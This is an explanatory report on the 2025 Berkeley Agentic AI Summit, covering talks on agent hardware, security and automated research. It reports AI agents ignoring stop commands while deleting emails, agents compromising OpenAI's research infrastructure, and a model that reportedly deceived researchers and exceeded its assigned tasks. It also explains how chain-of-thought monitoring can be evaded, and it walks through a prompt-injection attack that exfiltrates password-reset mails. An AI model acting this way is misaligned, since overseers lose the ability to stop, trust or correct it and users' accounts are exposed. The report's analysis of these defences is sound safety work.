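# The Agentic AI Summit at UC Berkeley, August 2025

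## The event, its programme and its speakers

The Agentic AI Summit was a one-day conference on AI agents at the University of California, Berkeley, on Saturday 2 August 2025. The Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI), a campus-wide research centre that the computer scientist Dawn Song co-directs, organised it. In five main-stage sessions, academics, company founders and an investor discussed how to build agents, what hardware and software they need, and how far to trust them with real work.

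An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps, largely on its own, by using other software. If someone needs a train to a wedding, a chatbot can explain how to buy the ticket, while an agent can find the date in the person's calendar, search the timetables, compare fares, fill in the booking form and pay. If the agent misreads the date, it buys the wrong ticket, which is worse than giving a wrong answer. Much of the worry about reliability and security at the summit starts from the fact that agents take actions as well as answer questions.

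Companies had automated office work before. Fortune's *From OpenAI to Nvidia researchers agree AI agents have a long way* (2025) describes an earlier generation of software that could copy data between programs but usually handled only one narrow task and failed on exceptions. Agents were supposed to be more flexible. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the year might bring the first agents to "join the workforce", and people in the industry began calling 2025 the year of agents. Sherwin Wu of OpenAI used the phrase, with a trademark sign, as the title of a talk at the summit. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere also used it on their page *Events & Workshops*, where they asked whether agents worked in the real world or were just hype.

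### Organisers and audience

The summit grew out of an open online course that Berkeley RDI ran on agents built from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The organisers wrote in a June 2025 forum post, *Agentic AI Summit 8/2 UC Berkeley* (rdi_berkeley, 2025), that the course had a following of about 25,000 learners. Early-bird tickets cost $25 for students, $60 for people from startups and $80 for people from industry, and students and independent developers could apply for a fee waiver. The livestream was free. Berkeley RDI also ran a competition for agent builders that summer and held a separate *Summit on Decentralization & AI 2025* on 3 August.

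Song was a Berkeley professor known for work on computer security, and she co-founded Virtue AI, a startup that sells companies tools for testing their AI systems with simulated attacks and protecting them in use. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) first reported in June 2026 that Song and two other founders were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. Chow (2026) reported the same month, in *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, that her title there is vice-president of AI research. The organisers still listed her as a Berkeley professor and co-director of the centre in August 2026.

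The organisers have given two different figures for online attendance. In an email to participants on 6 August 2025 with the subject line *Thank You for Making the Agentic AI Summit an Incredible Success*, which Karp (2025) forwarded to a mailing list, they reported over 2,000 people in person and more than 30,000 on the livestream. A year later, the ticket page for the next event, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit*, gave the same in-person figure but more than 40,000 online, and the July issue of Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) repeated the higher number. The later count may include people who watched the recordings afterwards, but the organisers do not explain the change or define an online participant in these sources, so the figure from the week of the event seems safer.

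### The mainstage programme

James Verbus attended the summit and published the fullest account of the day, with notes on every mainstage talk. The table takes its speakers and titles from that account, Verbus (2025), *From Demos to Deployment*. Sandbox Labs AI's *UC Berkeley Agentic AI Summit*, a post based on the livestream, lists the same speakers and titles for the three afternoon sessions. A dash means that neither these accounts nor the organisers' announcements give the speaker's employer.

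| Session | Speaker | Affiliation | Talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Dawn Song | UC Berkeley; Berkeley RDI | Opening remarks |
| 1. Building Infrastructure for Agents | Bill Dally | Nvidia | Hardware for AI Agents |
| | Ramine Roane | – | Architecting the Future of Agentic AI at Scale |
| | Chuan Li | – | Building AI Infrastructure as If Agents Were Human |
| | Jared Quincy Davis | – | Ember: The Inference-Time Scaling Architectures Framework |
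| 2. Frameworks & Stacks for Agentic Systems | Ion Stoica | UC Berkeley; Databricks; Anyscale | Keynote (no title recorded) |
| | Matei Zaharia | UC Berkeley; Databricks | Reflective Optimization with GEPA & DSPy |
| | Sherwin Wu | OpenAI | The Year of Agents™ |
| | Chi Wang | – | Visionary Stacks for Agentic Systems |
| | Jerry Liu | – | Context Engineering and MCP for Document Workflows |
| | Matt White | PyTorch Foundation (as of 2026) | No Agents Without Standards |
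| | Brad Axen | – | Goose: An Open-Source, Local AI Agent |
| 3. Foundations of Agents | Dawn Song | UC Berkeley; Berkeley RDI | Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI |
| | Ed Chi | Google DeepMind | Google Gemini Era: Bringing AI to Universal Assistant and the Real World |
| | Jakub Pachocki | OpenAI | Automating Discovery |
| | Sergey Levine | UC Berkeley; Physical Intelligence | Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for LLM Agents |
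| 4. Next-Generation Enterprise Agents | Burak Gokturk | Google Cloud | AI Trends and the Moment for Agentic Systems |
| | Arvind Jain | Glean | Transforming to an AI-Native Enterprise |
| | May Habib | Writer | From Execution to Supervision: Scaling Productivity with Agents |
| | Richard Socher | You.com | Search APIs for Accurate Answers and Agents |
| 5. Agents Transforming Industries | Michele Catasta | Replit | The Breakout Year of Coding Agents |
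| | Karthik Narasimhan | Sierra; Princeton | Reliable AI Agents for Tomorrow's World |
| | Adarsh Hiremath | Mercor | Future of Work in an AI Economy |
| | Snehal Antani | Horizon3 | Building Scalable AI Companies |
| | Vinod Khosla | Khosla Ventures | Fireside chat |

Each session also had a panel. Most speakers whose employers are known worked for companies that sell agents or the technology they run on, and several of the Berkeley professors also had companies.

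None of the five sessions was about governance. The organisers had promised in the listing for Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit 2025 Livestream* that policymakers would take part, but Verbus records none on the mainstage. The listing also mentions a second stage, the Frontier Stage, and a set of workshops. The programme above omits both because Verbus and Sandbox Labs AI wrote only about the mainstage.

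Much of the second session was about giving agents access to the data they need. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Whoever runs a database or a calendar service can write one MCP connector that works with any agent supporting the standard. Without a standard, developers write new code for each pairing of agent and service. According to Verbus's summary, Liu presented MCP as a way to plug in a data source while the agent is running. Axen's agent, Goose, keeps users' data on their own devices and relies on interchangeable MCP plugins. Wu thought the models were already good enough for many uses, and that wider use now depended on standard connectors, easier ways to build agents and lower running costs. White also wanted common standards for security and monitoring, and expected companies to hold back without them.

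Zaharia spoke about improving an agent without retraining its underlying model. In the method he presented, a model reviews its own attempts at a task and rewrites its own instructions. Verbus noted that on some tasks this closed up to about 80% of the gap to fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on examples of the task.

Speakers in three different sessions also argued for mixing models. Davis presented Ember, a framework that treats the choice and combination of several language models as an optimisation problem. Gokturk told businesses that model rankings change too fast to rely on a single one. Antani's company, which builds an automated hacker for testing defences, sends each question to the cheapest model that is accurate and fast enough. A result presented at the 2026 summit seems to support this advice. Ori Goshen, who runs the AI company AI21, described a chain in which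 a weak model drafts many candidates, a stronger one enriches them and a top model writes the final answer. *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* (Sadki, 2026) reports that Goshen got better quality at about a third of the cost of using the top model throughout.

### Bill Dally's figures on chips

An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task, and often each call can't start until the previous one finishes, so the speed and price of a single call matter more than they do for a chatbot. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, makes the point about speed in the abstract of a lecture for the University of Illinois' *ECE 500*. According to Verbus, Dally said at the summit that a single graphics processor's throughput had risen 1,000-fold in ten years for inference (running a model that has already been trained). Verbus lists four sources for the gain: better manufacturing (a factor of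 3), low-precision number formats (about 32), complex instructions (about 12.5) and sparsity (about 2).

Those factors multiply to 2,400 (3 × 32 × 12.5 × 2), not 1,000. Two of Dally's slide decks, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), show where the mismatch probably came from.

| Source of gain | Dally's slides, August 2023 | Dally's slides, November 2024 | Verbus's notes, August 2025 |
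| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 | – |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Stated gain | 1,000 in 10 years | 5,000 in 12 years | 1,000 in 10 years |

Verbus's version combines the 2024 factors with the 2023 total and omits the doubling in die size (the area of silicon in the chip). Dally may have mixed up the two years' figures on stage, or the mix-up may have happened in the note-taking. The published totals are consistent with the speeds on the slides, which list Nvidia's 2012 chip at 3.94 trillion operations a second, the H100 at 4,000 trillion and the B200 at 20,000 trillion. The H100 is therefore about 1,015 times as fast as the 2012 chip, and the B200 about 5,076 times.

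Number formats account for the largest share of the 5,000-fold gain. Early chips did this arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and the B200 can do it on 4-bit ones, which take far less circuitry and energy to multiply. In Dally's 2023 slides, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2. The 5,000-fold figure counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one, which is fair only if the model still works at the lower precision. Complex instructions reduce overhead. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, about twenty times as much as the simple multiply-and-add it might trigger. An instruction that handles a whole block of a matrix does much more arithmetic for each fetch and decode, so the overhead falls to roughly a quarter of the energy used for the arithmetic. Sparsity means skipping some of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training,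 where they are zero.

Manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3. Smaller number formats, the biggest contributor, have limited room left because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. In his 2024 slides, Dally nonetheless forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold gain from smaller and more specialised models.

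Verbus also reports Dally as saying that the computation used in training rose ten million-fold over ten years. The 2024 slides show the same rise over twelve years, at 3.8 times a year. Twelve years fits better, because at that rate computation would rise about 9 million-fold in twelve years but only about 600,000-fold in ten. Dally himself may have been imprecise, because the phrase "in the last decade" also appears in the Illinois abstract.

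### How good the record is

Verbus acknowledges using AI to help condense the notes, and most talks get a single sentence. The Dally figures, which are roughly right but need checking wherever a number matters, are a fair sample of the notes. Another attendee's post, *Berkley [sic] AI summit*, supports some of them. It lists Stoica, Zaharia and Song among the speakers and attributes the slow uptake of agents to too few connectors, the difficulty of building agents and the cost of running them. Verbus reports that Wu named the same three obstacles. The post does not date the event, but the match makes it likely that both writers attended the same one.

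Sandbox Labs AI's post is harder to rely on. It offers "direct quotes" from every afternoon speaker, many of them short and slogan-like, without timestamps. The same site also used Anthropic's model Claude to produce *Autonomous Intelligence*, a long imaginary panel discussion in which Khosla questions seven of the summit's speakers. The site labels the panel as imaginary, but a reader who meets a line from it elsewhere could easily take it for something Khosla said. In the post's two purported quotations from his closing chat, Khosla compares the moment to the arrival of electricity and remarks on how well capital, compute and talent have aligned. Verbus's notes on the chat mention neither idea. The post is useful for titles, affiliations and session times, but its quotations need checking against a recording or transcript before anyone repeats them as a speaker's words.

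The organisers' messages are good evidence for dates, prices and the line-up, but weaker evidence for the event's size and importance, because the organisers, unlike Fortune's journalist, had a stake in promoting it.

### The 2026 summit

Berkeley RDI held the summit again on 1 and 2 August 2026, with standard tickets at $499. The August issue of its *Agentic AI Weekly* reports about 5,000 people in person, about 100,000 viewers online and about 200 speakers on four stages. Sadki, whose organisation attended, also puts the crowd at close to 5,000. Sadki describes a session on safety and says several speakers asked who is accountable when an agent does harm.

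## Dawn Song on agent security, and what was said about governance

Song's afternoon talk, "Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI", was the summit's main treatment of security, but the available accounts of it are short. Verbus's one sentence on it in *From Demos to Deployment* says that Song wanted security and safety evaluation to come before deployment, with defence in depth, least privilege and open platforms for simulated attacks as research priorities. A post by Sandbox Labs AI adds that Song expected attackers to become more interested in agents, distinguished between protecting AI from attack and limiting its misuse, and proposed using AI to write provably secure software.

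Sandbox Labs AI's quotations generally need care, but the ones from Song look accurate. In one, Song says that the attacker "always follows the footsteps of technology development, sometimes even leads it". *Lecture 12*, a set of notes on a lecture Song gave in December 2025 under the same title as the Berkeley talk, contains almost the same remark. Song had also used that title for a lecture in April 2025, and a similar one, *Towards Building Safe and Secure AI* (2025), for a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR. These other talks are a fair guide to Song's reasoning, though not to exactly what Song said at Berkeley.

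### Safety and security

In the December lecture, Song defined AI safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world, and AI security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. An agent that misunderstands its owner and deletes the wrong files is unsafe even if nobody attacked it. If a stranger tricks the agent into deleting files, a security failure has caused the harm.

*Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI*, a 2026 slide deck by Song and Matt White of the Linux Foundation, gives an example of an accident without an attacker. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, let an agent manage an inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent ran short of working memory, and the process that condensed its history dropped that instruction. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails within minutes and ignored the stop commands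 that Yue sent by phone. Yue had to run to the computer and shut the programs down.

That agent had full access to a mailbox, which an attacker would want. In the December lecture, Song said attackers matter more with AI than with earlier technology because they gain more by hijacking AI as it controls more systems, and can do more damage with it as it becomes more capable.

### A hidden instruction in an email

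Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Suppose an email assistant can search, send and delete messages, and its owner asks every morning for a summary of new mail. An attacker sends a newsletter containing a line of white text on a white background, which the owner doesn't notice. The line instructs the assistant to find any password-reset emails, forward them to an outside address and then delete the newsletter. The assistant's language model receives the newsletter and the owner's request in the same stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. If the model treats the line as an instruction, the assistant carries it out with the tools its owner gave it.

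Song and White compare this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers dealt with that by passing commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no such separation. Ordinary access controls don't help much, because the assistant never exceeds its permissions.

The summit accounts mention least privilege and defence in depth without explaining them. The abstract of a 2026 talk by Song adds privilege separation, and the 2026 slides add monitoring. Each of these measures would limit the damage in the email case but make the agent somewhat less useful.

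Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. An assistant that summarises mail needs permission only to read it. If it can't send mail, it can't forward the password emails, even if the newsletter contains instructions to do so, although the attacker could still corrupt the summary. But an owner who wants help with routine replies then has to send every draft by hand. Song and White prefer permissions that change with the task, and point to a system called Progent as a model. Such a rule might let the assistant reply within an existing conversation but never write to a new address. Somebody has to write these rules, and strict ones will block some legitimate work.

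Separation of privileges means that no component both reads strangers' text and holds dangerous tools. One model could read the newsletter and fill in fixed fields, such as the sender, the date and a category. A second model, which can send mail, would see only those fields. The hidden order then can't reach the second model unless a field accepts free text. But the split makes it harder to handle the many emails with requests that the owner does want the assistant to act on, such as sending a colleague the agenda.

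Monitoring can catch some of what gets past the other protections. The system could raise an alarm when the assistant first tries to forward a password email to an unknown address, and hold the message until the owner approves it, since an alarm after sending would be too late to keep the password secret. But frequent approval requests use up the time the assistant was supposed to save, and people soon start clicking yes without reading. The stop command also has to work, and in Yue's case it did not.

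Defence in depth means using several independent protections so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. If three protections each missed one attack in ten and failed independently, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But independence is hard to achieve. If the monitor is another language model that reads the same newsletter, the line that fooled the assistant may fool the monitor too. Song and White recommend four layers: filtering inputs, training the model to rank its owner's instructions above retrieved text, restricting actions, and monitoring. Restricting actions seems the most dependable, since the restrictions hold even when an attack has fooled the model.

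Testing an agent before deployment can reveal which protections fail before an attacker does. Song and White describe AgentXploit, which runs such tests automatically. It analysed the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, and found that OpenHands reads bug reports and can run commands. It then wrote a malicious bug report that made OpenHands shut down part of its own infrastructure. Song had a commercial interest in recommending such tests, since Virtue AI sold simulated attacks of this kind. The advice is still good, but a pass only means that the agent withstood the attacks in the test, and an agent that later gains a new tool needs testing again.

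### The evidence on misuse

Neither summit account records what evidence Song gave for the worry about misuse. In a talk that November, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), Song relied on two benchmarks, CyberGym and BountyBench. Song co-authored both, and both were already public by the time of the summit.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects and that developers have since fixed. An agent receives the old code, typically about 390,000 lines, and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The researchers run that input on the old and repaired versions, with detectors that crash the program when it misuses memory. The attempt counts only if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not.

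The best agent without extended reasoning used Claude Sonnet 4 and reproduced 17.9% of the flaws. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300, but OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the summit, so Song can't have shown that result there. Agents mostly solved the easier cases. They succeeded only about 10% of the time when the known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for about two-thirds of the flaws. They also found 34 flaws that the software's developers did not know about, nine by accident during the benchmark runs and 25 in a search of 431 current projects with no description to work from.

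Scores on CyberGym have since come close to the maximum. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives 83.1% for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. In August 2026, *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026) reported 97% for AESIR, a system from the security company TrendAI.

| System | Flaws reproduced | Source |
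| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 22.0% (sample of 300) | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one attempt per flaw | about 28% | Song |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 attempts per flaw | about 67% | Song |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* |
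| TrendAI's AESIR | 97% | Gibson |

That is a rise from about 270 flaws to about 1,460, out of 1,507. The rows are not strictly comparable. Sonnet 4.5 went from 28% to 67% when given thirty attempts instead of one, so larger testing budgets may account for part of the rise. Defenders can take little comfort from this, because attackers can also pay for more attempts.

By mid-2026 such tests had trouble separating the best models. The research group Epoch AI pointed out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, and Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, described this as a general problem. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which Song also co-wrote, introduced a harder successor with 920 flaws from 139 projects. The agent gets no description and has to find a flaw, trigger it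 and repair it without breaking the project's own tests. In a June 2026 newsletter, Berkeley RDI reported success rates of about 60% for the newest models on the whole task, counting any genuine flaw they found, and about 80% for the strongest agents when they only had to repair a flaw already identified for them.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 flaws from 25 real systems, for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Agents had to find a flaw without being told about it, exploit one from a description, or repair one. In one of the systems, a platform called Lunary, any user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it, and the repair added one condition to a database command.

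OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running the o3 model, found the highest share of flaws, 12.5%. It exploited 47.5% of those described to it and repaired 90%. A simpler agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% and repaired 60%. There seems to be no series of later scores for BountyBench like the one for CyberGym.

In November Song said that agents could earn on the order of tens of thousands of dollars from these bounties. That fits the agents' combined total better than any single agent's earnings. Zhang and colleagues reach $69,508 for repairs by adding up eight agents, several of which fixed the same flaws. No single agent would have earned more than $17,872 from finding and repairing flaws combined.

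Despite the high repair scores, Song expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to fix them all and get the fixes installed. Song cited an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to install fixes, so an AI that writes a patch in minutes removes only a small part of the delay.

The repair scores are probably too high as well. BountyBench accepts a patch if the software still passes its checks and one known exploit stops working. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet held two 2026 models to a stricter standard, under which a patch had to close every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaves. Few patches met that standard. The models often closed only some routes, or added a check that satisfied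 the tests but left the cause in place. The study used just six flaws, all severe and complicated, so its results can't be used as a general failure rate.

Attackers' actual use of AI is harder to measure. In *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security*, an undated talk that is probably earlier, Song judged that AI helped attackers mainly to deceive people and was still of limited use for attacking machines. That has changed to some extent. According to the page for SANS's security course *SEC536*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that 48% of the malicious actors the company tracked had gained meaningful capability from AI between July 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic presumably sees mostly people who already use AI, so the share among all attackers may well be lower. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, agreed in September 2026 that attackers use AI for phishing,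 copying websites and parts of their operations, but saw little evidence that they routinely use it to create attacks on unknown flaws. Most criminals can still get by with exploiting flaws that are years old. On this evidence, Song was right that attackers would adopt AI, but the benchmark scores are a poor guide to how they use it.

### Code that comes with a proof

Song's long-term answer is to build software without these flaws. Sandbox Labs AI quotes Song at the summit suggesting that AI agents could go beyond games such as Go and prove theorems about programs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, for example that it never reads memory outside the space reserved for it. Someone first writes the property in a formal language. An AI then writes the program and a proof that the property holds for every input the statement covers. Nobody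 has to trust the AI, because a separate, much simpler program checks each step of the proof and rejects the proof if it is faulty.

A proof like that would rule out the memory errors that make up CyberGym, so there would be no patch for a hospital to install 471 days late. Writing such proofs used to take too much labour. Song and White report that AI systems at first completed only 3.6% of the proofs in Verina, a benchmark for code with proofs, and that a system from the company Harmonic now completes 96.8%. That rise supports Song's view that AI could make such proofs practical, although a benchmark score can't show how well the method would work on a large program.

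A proof covers only the property stated. If someone proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, the proof does not cover larger inputs or any other kind of fault. Proving memory safety would not rule out the Lunary flaw either, because deleting a stranger's project involves no memory error. To rule it out, someone would have had to think to specify that only a project's owners may delete it.

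The email assistant, too, could still forward the passwords even if every line of its code were proved free of memory errors. A proof could guarantee that its send function never accepts an address outside an approved list, which would enforce least privilege much more firmly. It is far harder to state formally that the assistant should follow only what its owner really wants. Song and White write that no amount of sophistication can overcome a mathematical proof. That is true for the proved property if the proof's assumptions hold, but attackers can still target whatever the property leaves out.

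### Governance inside companies

Most of what other speakers said about controlling agents concerned standards and rules for the companies that use them. Matt White wanted the common standards for security and monitoring to be open and to mature together, and Verbus adds that White proposed the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, as the neutral steward. Without common standards, a company that buys its agent from one supplier and its mail system from another could struggle to reconstruct an attack if the two keep incompatible logs. According to the slides with Song, a foundation for open agent standards had 170 member organisations and seven working groups by 2026, including one on governance, risk and regulation. That shows plenty of interest, but setting up a working group is only an early step towards a standard that suppliers follow.

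Arvind Jain, who runs the workplace-search company Glean, argued that a business should train its staff first and then rebuild its processes on one secure platform that applies the same rules everywhere. Glean sells such a platform. Consistent rules matter because an agent can reach data through many routes. If the payroll system doesn't let an employee see a colleague's salary, the employee shouldn't be able to get it by asking an agent that the marketing department set up. According to Sandbox Labs AI, Jain also thought that access to a company's knowledge was a bigger bottleneck than the model. This is in tension with least privilege, since an agent that can search everything is more useful but also more dangerous to lose control of. Shared permission rules reduce the conflict, but an agent acting for a senior manager could still read a great deal.

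The panels were less specific. Verbus reports that the foundations panel wanted rigorous guardrails and evaluation, and that the industries panel considered human checks mandatory until agents prove reliable. May Habib likewise described supervising agents by isolating them, tracing what they do and limiting their authority.

Neither Verbus nor Sandbox Labs AI records any discussion of legislation, regulators or legal liability. Vinod Khosla came closest to public policy when he warned that guilds and politics would determine how fast people adopt AI. He was talking about obstacles to adoption, and the notes don't record him proposing any rules. The lack of policy discussion leaves a gap on security, the subject of Song's talk, because a company's internal rules can restrain its own agents but not outsiders who use AI to attack its software.

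Song had discussed policy on other occasions. The programme of ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, describes a talk in which Song called for a "sociotechnical approach" to AI safety, addressing society as well as technology. The title of a December 2024 lecture by Song included both agent safety and "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy". The April 2025 lecture had the same title as the summit talk, which did not mention policy.

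## Jakub Pachocki and Sergey Levine on more capable agents

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Sergey Levine, of Berkeley and the robotics company Physical Intelligence, spoke in the same session as Song. Both discussed how agents might do better than the people they learn from. Pachocki's talk is better documented, with an automatic transcript of all eleven minutes, *Automating Discovery* (Pachocki, 2025). Levine's is covered only by a sentence in *From Demos to Deployment* and a short entry in a Sandbox Labs AI post. That post also quotes Pachocki twice, matching the transcript almost word for word, which is some reason to trust its two quotations from Levine.

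### The missing insight

Pachocki said OpenAI's big goal was to automate research, meaning to discover new insights and develop new technologies. He expected faster technological progress to be the most important consequence of AI and to become the main driver of progress in AI itself.

Pachocki's evidence came from two contests held in the previous few weeks. At the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals in Tokyo, programmers had ten hours to work on one very difficult problem. OpenAI's model beat everyone but one contestant, who found an approach the model had not found. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems perfectly, enough for a gold medal, but made no progress on the sixth and hardest. Google DeepMind's model did equally well. Pachocki concluded that the models could beat most humans but were "missing this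 one big insight", and he didn't think the similarity between the two results was accidental.

Two contests are very little evidence, and there is a simpler explanation. A model that can solve problems up to a certain difficulty will solve the five easier Olympiad problems and fail the hardest one, whether that one needs a new idea or just a longer argument. The AtCoder result is even harder to interpret because the contest had only one problem. The winner used an approach the model had missed, but the finalists who lost to the model presumably missed it too, and that doesn't show they were incapable of new ideas.

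Better versions of the same models went on to solve such problems, which suggests that the models had not lacked a whole kind of ability. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, a March 2026 podcast interview published by The Transcript Desk, Pachocki already counted the sixth Olympiad problem among the milestones OpenAI had reached. In July, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores on that year's Olympiad.

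Open problems are a better test of new insight than Olympiad problems, whose answers are already known. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians had not found it in eighty years, so it is hard to argue that models can't produce new insights.

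They can't yet produce them on demand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The number of results is remarkable, but Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

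Pachocki also concluded from the contests that clean, easily measured benchmarks were running out, and that OpenAI would have to turn to longer and vaguer tasks in which models use tools. This conclusion has needed less revision than his other one. He had been reluctant to put much effort into tool use while improving the models' reasoning in isolation could still bring large gains. By August 2025 he thought the models were clever enough that even measuring their abilities required connecting them to the real world.

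### From intern to researcher

That autumn OpenAI put dates on its goal. The Information reported Pachocki's prediction that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), Pachocki defined the intern as a system to which one can delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. In the podcast he said that a full researcher would differ in how long it could work alone and how vague its instructions could be. An intern can test a specific idea for improving a model, while a full researcher could start from "Go solve alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.)

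OpenAI reached the intern target on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

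More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Agents need more help as tasks become more complex, so tasks lasting several days presumably need even more. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI gave MIT Technology Review one reason to expect this, which is that the odds of success tend to fall when an agent has to get several tasks right in a row.

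High-level planning also made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. In March, according to The Decoder, Pachocki trusted AI to run experiments that had once taken him a week, but would not let it design a whole system. So choosing what to work on, probably the part of research where insight matters most, was still mainly a human job. Progress in mathematics may also be a poor guide to progress in choosing research problems. Pachocki wrote in his September essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

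### Layers of safety

An agent that works alone for days has more opportunities to do harm, and Pachocki spent part of the talk on how to prevent that harm. He started with what the system is really trying to accomplish. He then discussed whether it follows instructions reliably and resists attacks such as prompt injection. Finally, he covered physical and systemic limits, meaning control and monitoring that don't rely on the model behaving well.

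A research agent might be asked to raise a new model's score on a test. An agent with good values wouldn't train the model on the test's answers, because it would understand that its employer wants a better model, not just a higher score. If its values fail, an explicit rule against opening the answer file may still stop it. But an agent that follows instructions reliably may also follow a prompt injection that tells it to open the file, so it also needs to be robust to such attacks. If an attack succeeds anyway, or the agent was deceiving its employer all along, the answers are safe only if they are on a machine the agent can't reach, or if someone monitoring the agent steps in.

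Outer limits alone may not be enough, because a research agent needs wide access to code and computers, and a capable one may find a way around them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Pachocki wrote that the agents in that incident had followed a rule against manipulating people, but had taken other actions outside their task that went against the spirit of the values they had learned. Their training had not fully carried over to a new situation, and the limits around them had also failed to stop them.

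OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI rewards the outcome and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. But in the same essay Pachocki warned that this kind of monitoring was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out their reasoning. Unlike a locked machine, chain-of-thought monitoring therefore depends partly on how the model behaves.

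OpenAI also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before the company uses it internally, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reportedly canceled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times for the same decision.

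OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. The failures were in the inner layers, motivation and obedience, and testing revealed them before customers could use the model. One model doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a company can make an agent more independent without making it trustworthy enough to release.

Pachocki also raised what he called a less technical question, which was how such systems should be used and governed if OpenAI succeeds. He didn't answer it at the summit. In his September 2026 essay, he called for safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and for voluntary slowdowns until those standards exist. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

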